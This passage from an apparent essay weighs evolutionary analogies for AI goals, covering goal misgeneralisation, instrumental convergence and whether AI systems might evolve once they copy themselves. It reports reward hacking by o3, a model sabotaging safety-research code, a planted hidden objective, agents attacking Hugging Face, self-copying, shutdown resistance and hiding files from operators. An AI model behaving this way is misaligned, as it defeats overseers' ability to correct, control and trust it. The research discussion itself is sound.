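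Selection also accumulates information slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could add only a handful of bits to our ancestors' genomes per generation. If it added five, it would have added about 160 kilobytes over the roughly 250,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, less than the size of many digital photos.

Reinforcement learning on tasks is closer to natural selection in how little information its feedback provides. An attempt at a task may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and if the only feedback is whether it succeeded, that feedback provides at most one bit. But gradient descent uses that bit to adjust the parameters that produced the attempt, whereas selection has no comparable way to pass what a squirrel learned about its woods into its offspring's genes.

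Both sides in the debate use these differences. Yudkowsky and Soares think the small genome helped to make people honest. It had no room for a full guide to when lying helps, so it was simpler to build people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent, they argue, has plenty of room for such a guide. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a genome could hardly specify an abstract goal that every adult would have in every environment, so evolution's failure to do this is weak evidence about what developers can do by setting parameters directly. On this view, the genome corresponds to the design of the network and its training, and nobody expects that design alone to give a system the right goals.

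The essay gives a good reason not to assume that evolution's failure will carry over to AI. But an AI system with room to store the right goal may still not learn it in training, as the red doors show.

Unlike evolution, training involves people who intend a result, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares it to breeding animals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought that humans bred for friendliness would quite plausibly be friendly across the range of present human behaviour, though this might not hold at abilities far beyond ours. A dog breeder who sees a puppy bite can decide not to breed from it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that training, like natural selection, rewards behaviour without anyone knowing which internal mechanisms produce it. Dog breeders largely didn't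 know this either, and they still produced tame dogs. But an AI system's mistakes may be harder to spot than a dog's bite.

Finally, a language model can learn what honesty is from human writing before anyone rewards it for being honest. Natural selection couldn't give mice the goal of having grandchildren, because mice can't represent grandchildren. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and a system can predict what a kind person will say without being kind. They are right, but learning from human text still removes one obstacle that evolution faced, which is that an animal can't have a goal it can't represent.

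### Did evolution really fail?

Some critics reject the claim that humans failed to pursue what selection favoured. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, argues that selection never targeted fitness. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for pale colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "pale" allele, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all the moths with two copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. The allele rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of all copies of the gene. It has higher fitness only because the breeder is choosing pale moths.

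Sotala thinks fitness in the wild is also only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits keep changing. Soot in industrial England favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. He thinks humans still want most of the things that selection favoured wanting, including sex, children and their children's safety. Foragers had smaller families than farmers long before modern contraception, so choosing to have few children may be an old response to circumstances. If developers kept training an AI system for one thing, he would expect it to keep pursuing that thing more reliably than humans have.

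Biologists have used fitness to predict how wasps adjust their ratio of sons to daughters, so the concept is more than a label for whatever traits selection favored. Sotala is right that people kept many of the desires that evolved through selection. But in new surroundings, those desires led people to have fewer children. Developers could face a similar problem if an AI system's goals stayed the same but led to unintended results in a new setting.

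Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people care about their genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, also on the book's website, they imagine a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and prevents all disease. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it. Soares had asked a similar question about children made of silicon in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). *The Evolution Argument Sucks* answers that selection favours the passing on of traits, whichever molecules carry them, so these parents would still be succeeding in evolutionary terms. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it doesn't explain why sperm banks need to advertise for donors, when donating would pass on a man's traits.

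In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) thinks the size of the human population shows that evolution succeeded. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he argues, we might have found the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out.

Readers of Cannell's post replied that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to the total. The selfish φ6 phages spread even though they left the whole population worse off, and a gene like that could spread until its species went extinct. Cannell considers this a quibble because humans haven't failed by any reasonable measure. He may be right that humans have done well so far. But people can do well by evolution's measure while wanting something else, just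 as an agent that wants red things does well while all the doors are red.

Another objection, from Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), is that evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole system. He develops this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Pope argues that humans made such a leap in ability once culture let them pass on more of what they learned during their lives. Before that, most of it died with them. Afterwards, knowledge built up far faster than selection could adjust what people wanted.

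Pope finds no such gap in ordinary AI training, where the same updates can change both a system's knowledge and its goals. To recreate the gap, developers would have to build a second learner without human aims inside the system, let it learn vastly more than the outer process does, and leave it unsupervised. This is a strong objection to predicting a sudden leap in AI from the one humans had. It matters less for the red doors, where the problem is that two aims earn the same reward. A system that works for days from its own notes may learn some things outside training, though developers can read the notes and train it again.

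Critics also object that humans are only one species, and an unusual one. The best reply is that no other species understands what selection favoured, so only humans can show that a creature may understand this and still not want it. That is enough for the weak conclusion, but the strong one requires knowing how often this happens and how large the mismatch tends to be, which we can't learn from one species. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend using biological analogies with care.

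They also think it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream. Falk Lieder disagrees in a 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He thinks such tastes were predictable, because a mechanism that evolved to detect something useful will also respond to other things. Someone might have predicted that people would like foods sweeter than any fruit without predicting ice cream. Predicting the kind of mistake may be enough for AI developers, because they would then know what to test.

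### Is predicting text a goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have goals. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that their goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The text a model learns from already exists, and predicting it doesn't change it, just as forecasting rain doesn't change the weather.

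In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that learning to imitate text is a very short form of reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded according to how good the guess was. He shows that the two kinds of training are related, but he doesn't answer Sutton, because the guess has no effect on which token comes next.

Sutton's objection is much weaker for systems that developers have trained on tasks with reinforcement learning. He accepted in the interview that a system solving mathematical problems can have the goal of finding a proof. He distinguished this from acting in the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience. Programming lies between the two. A system can change code, run it, see an error and try something else. Its actions affect what it sees next and it can recover from mistakes,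 so by Sutton's own standard it could have a goal.

That doesn't show that the system represents a goal. It might have learned a large set of habits that usually lead to working code, just as some simple learners find food without predicting that their actions will lead to it. Even if the system does represent a goal, the reward doesn't show which one. A system rewarded whenever its code passes some tests might be aiming to write good code or only to pass the tests.

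Patel also points out that evolution produced animals that learn from reward before some of them came to imitate others, while AI developers begin with imitation and add reward later. By the time they reward a language model, it has already learned a great deal about how people pursue their goals, so it is hard to predict the model's goals from the reward alone.

### What trained systems come to pursue

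*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution now to estimating the casualties in a current war from the average of past wars, even though there are reports from the war itself. Researchers can train AI systems and see what they do.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues ran a test similar to the red doors example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, on the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

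The agent may have learned only to keep moving right, so the experiment doesn't show that it represented the end of the level as a goal. Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent missed the coin much less often when they put it in random places in 2 per cent of the training levels. That is encouraging, but it helps only developers who already suspect that the coin's position matters.

More recent models sometimes cheat at their tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see exactly how the first set was scored. In one attempt at the first set, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but instead it found the correct answer already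 computed by the scoring software and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such cheating was what the user wanted, its answer was no every time.

If o3's training had rewarded high scores on similar tasks, it was pursuing something close to its training objective. That would make it more like a person who wanted as many descendants as possible than like one who used contraception, even though it could say what people wanted from it and did something else. Pursuing a good score can therefore be a problem in itself when the score doesn't quite measure what the developers wanted.

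In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model that cheats has learned many separate tricks or something more general. They gave a model invented documents about 52 biases in the programs that score AI answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the five it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have learned to do whatever it believed the programs would score highly.

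Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. Marks and colleagues had planted this goal, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.

How developers describe a task can matter as much as the reward. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage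 the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

In other training runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The models had been rewarded for much the same actions but turned out very different, apparently because cheating with permission didn't teach the model that it was the kind of system that betrays people. Nobody could have explained to a squirrel's ancestors what hoarding nuts was supposed to mean, which is a good reason not to infer a language model's goals from evolution. But the researchers had chosen these tasks because they allowed cheating, and developers won't always know where to give permission.

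## Would AI systems acquire the drives of evolved creatures?

Animals try not to be killed, and many fight over food or mates, because ancestors that did so left more descendants. An AI system with drives like these might resist being switched off or retrained. Whether AI systems will have such drives depends partly on whether anything besides natural selection can produce them.

### No selection, no instinct

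In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI systems won't acquire the drives of evolved creatures. They write that intelligence is a means to reach a goal and doesn't supply the goal. In animals, intelligence comes with a drive to survive because it evolved by helping them survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun add that intelligence and dominance don't reliably go together even in animals. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in close groups without clear hierarchies.

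Elephants are good evidence that a clever animal needn't want to dominate others, but even an elephant with no interest in rank will run from a hunter to survive. The argument that AI systems will lack a drive to survive because they didn't evolve is weaker. Birds fly because selection favoured wings, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved, and AI systems may likewise get a drive to survive from some other source.

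AI systems might acquire these drives from human writing. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) restates the older view that AI agents without our biological and cultural history will most likely not share our drives unless someone programs them in. But language models get some of that history, because they learn from text written by people who wanted to live. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, compares this text to a genome, since both supply ready-made values and behaviour. He thinks reports of AI systems trying to preserve themselves are better explained by imitation of people than by any drive of the systems' own. He may be right, but a system that tries to avoid being switched off could succeed even if it is only imitating people.

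### Dogs, cats and software

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems evolve in a minimal sense. They start from Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. Commercial AI roughly meets these conditions, because companies release different models, drop some and base new ones on others.

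Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. So the conditions alone don't determine whether selection will favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think this depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, so present systems are domesticated. If systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. Domestication is a matter of degree. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated.

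A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition between companies must make AI more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing in 1988. But a flaw in an AI system may be harder to notice than a plane crash, because it may stay hidden until circumstances change. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders succeeded without understanding heredity, but they also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

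Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), argues that people confuse two meanings of "goal". In evolved creatures, goals are bundles of drives that hold in every situation and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. For example, a chess program tries to win the current game but has no goal of ever playing another.

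This describes the chess program well, but many cases fall between the two meanings. Animals' drives also depend on context, since a well-fed animal stops looking for food and a honeybee will die to defend its colony. An AI agent asked to keep a company's website running for a year may have no instincts or sense of self, but it has to pursue that aim through many situations, including some nobody foresaw.

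### Could AI systems begin to evolve?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks domestication may not last. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and to seek power. He compares dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. He expects many agents whose behaviour depends on what helps them spread, whereas others picture a single system pursuing its objective to the extreme. An agent that grabbed too much power might do worse than its rivals. Estep objects that AI systems seem to lack much of what natural selection usually works on, such as large populations of variants and a regular supply of new variation.

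In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the idea in the journal PNAS. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what gets copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves and compete without human control. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive, though they can't leave the computer they run on.

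Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons to worry particularly about AI breeding in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its account of the paper. The first is that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't help them escape, such as producing more milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape. The second is that any imperfect attempt to stop something from reproducing favours the variants that evade it.

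Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and each turns into ten every day. A daily clean-up removes 95 per cent of them, so their number halves each day. One copy has a change that makes it harder to find, and the clean-up removes only 80 per cent of its descendants, so their number doubles each day. After ten days there are about 980 ordinary copies and 1,020 evasive ones. The total falls every day until then, so the clean-up looks like a success, but after that the total rises.

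The example assumes that copies differ in ways they pass on. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so Boudry and Friederich ask where the variation would come from. An AI agent could supply it by rewriting its own instructions, and its copies would inherit the changes. Boudry and Friederich wouldn't call this blind selection, because the agent would be planning its own evolution. But people wouldn't control the process either, so it wouldn't offer the reassurance that human control provides in dog breeding.

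Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that current methods of developing AI are all forms of breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code of AI agents and keeps the promising versions. Boudry notes that people chose the programming tests that decide which versions do well. Müller and his colleagues had also argued that many different users now copy and change AI models, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders produced medieval crop varieties, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one selfish type. If some users select addictive systems, he blames human intentions, as with cigarettes.

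However, breeders don't always intend what they select for. Darwin called this "unconscious selection". If people keep whichever AI companion they find hardest to give up, companions may become harder to give up without any company planning it. This could be bad for people even if no AI system has a drive to survive.

In *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), a shorter version of his case published in PNAS, Boudry calls the warning about how close the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, but would happen about 100 times in a million tasks. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without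 being explicitly asked to. They grant that this copying didn't result from evolution, but think it could let evolution begin.

They conclude that governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His example shows that we should compare the risks of acting with those of waiting, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI systems are to start evolving.

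The two sides disagree less about what to do, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. To apply such rules before a disaster, regulators would need to know when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds to determine this in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

### Reasons to stay switched on

An AI system might try to stay in operation without having evolved. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence", because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summed up the argument about survival as "you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot that wanted to deliver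 the coffee could reason this way without fearing death or valuing its own existence.

This reason is stronger the longer the task takes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone will switch a system off for good. If its task takes an hour, the system has almost nothing to gain by preventing this. If the task takes 100 days, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing, so making sure nobody could switch it off would nearly triple its chance of success.

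A system has less reason to resist being switched off if another copy could finish the job, or if resisting would probably fail and make people suspicious. It may have no reason if its aim includes letting its operators stop it. To resist, the system must also be able to represent being switched off and work out what would follow. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, which shows that skill alone doesn't produce resistance. But a chess program considers only moves on the board, none of which affects whether anyone turns the computer off. An agent that manages a company's computers might well have information about how it can be switched off.

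Estep objects that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind a system with one fixed final goal. Present language models serve the passing goals of millions of users, and he compares such a model to a river, whose water is always changing. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to defend itself just to finish answering a question that takes seconds. But the argument that a system would protect itself in order to achieve its goal applies even if the goal lasts only as long as the task, and a user can supply such a goal.

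Estep worries instead that people look after AI systems. Companies protect their models from theft and interference, and they buy the chips and energy to improve them. A model can therefore gain much of what a survival drive would lead it to seek without having one, just as wheat gets fertiliser and protection from insects without wanting either.

AI systems also pursue outcomes that nobody asked for. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked. If METR is right, the agents apparently attacked another company to do well on a test, and did serious harm without anything like an instinct for survival or dominance.

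Boudry would deny that this was a real motive. He argues that a language model that seems to deceive people is imitating human behaviour, and that the deception serves no one's interests. Genes have interests in his sense because their future numbers depend on what they do, whereas the number of future copies of a model doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

But an interest in this sense is different from an aim. A couple who use contraception have an aim that works against the spread of their genes. To find out whether an AI agent has an aim, researchers can change what its actions achieve. If it stops studying a scorer once the scorer no longer affects its result, imitation is a less likely explanation for the behavior. Anthony Dickinson used a similar test on rats.

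### Does a machine need a stake in its goals?

In 2025 the biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein defended a more basic objection. They argued that machines can't have goals of their own because, unlike organisms, they don't maintain themselves and so have no stake in what happens. An AI system's hardware doesn't rebuild itself, and the system loses nothing it needs if it fails at its task.

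People have good reason to be wary of seeing goals where there are none. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) describes how they evolved to see agents readily when unsure, in surroundings very different from a conversation with a computer. Language models can describe wants fluently, but this alone is weak evidence that they have any.

The objection is most convincing as a claim about whether things can go well or badly for the machine. If nothing matters to an AI system, we don't wrong it by switching it off, as we might wrong an animal. The objection is a much weaker guide to what the system will do. A guided missile doesn't maintain itself either, but it still follows its target. And unlike a fork, an AI agent might resist being given a new purpose, for example by hiding files from the person who came to change its instructions. That would be a problem even if the goal belonged to someone else.

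Self-maintenance also comes in degrees. An AI agent could restart its own programs after a crash and pay for the computers it ran on. It would still depend on people to make the chips, but a cheetah also depends on gazelles for food. Anyone who defends the objection would have to say how much of its upkeep a machine must do itself before its goals become its own.

### What viruses can teach about AI

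Viruses show that something can do great harm without wanting to. The rabies virus can make an animal aggressive and spreads through saliva when the animal bites. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites rabies as an example of a simple thing exploiting a much more intelligent one. The virus has no concept of a dog, a bite or its next victim. So even if Boudry is right that present AI systems want nothing, they could still be harmful. He himself says that a virus "may not 'want' to kill you" but can still do a lot of damage.

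Viruses are a poor guide to the behavior of a system that represents outcomes and plans for them. The table compares viruses with three other things that people might want to stop.

| | Who controls its copying | How it gets round an obstacle | Why it might resist being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Nobody | Mutants that can get round it leave more copies | Variants that escaped control left more descendants |
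| Dog | Mostly breeders | It learns by trying | It inherited fear and a dislike of pain |
| Chess program | Its makers and users | It searches for a better move | It has no reason to, since shutdown isn't part of the game |
| AI agent with a long task | Developers, and anyone who has a copy of the model | It can try a new plan within the same attempt | Stopping might leave the task undone, or it might imitate people |

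A line of viruses gets around an obstacle only over generations, but a blocked AI agent may find another route within minutes. It might also prepare for a defence it has only read about, which no virus can do. Someone who treated the agent like a virus would watch for gradual changes over many copies and could miss a single system making a new plan.

In other ways viruses are harder to stop than AI systems. They copy themselves in ordinary cells without anyone having to supply them. A large language model may fill hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive chips, so a stray copy would have fewer places to run. Smaller models and cheaper chips would reduce this obstacle.

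Selection can act on AI systems because it doesn't depend on what the copies are made of. If AI systems copied themselves with inherited differences, those that were better at spreading would become more common, whether or not any of them wanted to spread. Like an animal, an AI system that learns can also come to want something other than what it was selected or trained for. Fear, hunger and rivalry don't carry over so directly, because they evolved in animals that had to eat and could be killed. An AI system might imitate these drives or find it useful to act as if it had them, but its intelligence alone is not a good reason to expect it to have them all.

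Boudry finds some comfort in biology even if AI systems go feral. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory. He also says that viruses often become less deadly, though only some do, and only some of the time. Parasites that spare their hosts often do so because they need them alive. AI systems now need people to run power stations and make chips, but they might need them less if machines took over that work.

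Boudry himself mentions an exception: our ancestors hunted several species of large animals to extinction. Those hunters could plan and could change their methods far faster than their prey could evolve. Boudry thinks we would be better placed than those animals, because we would have domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. That would work only if the domesticated systems were at least roughly as capable as the feral ones, and if breeding had made them as obedient as they seemed.
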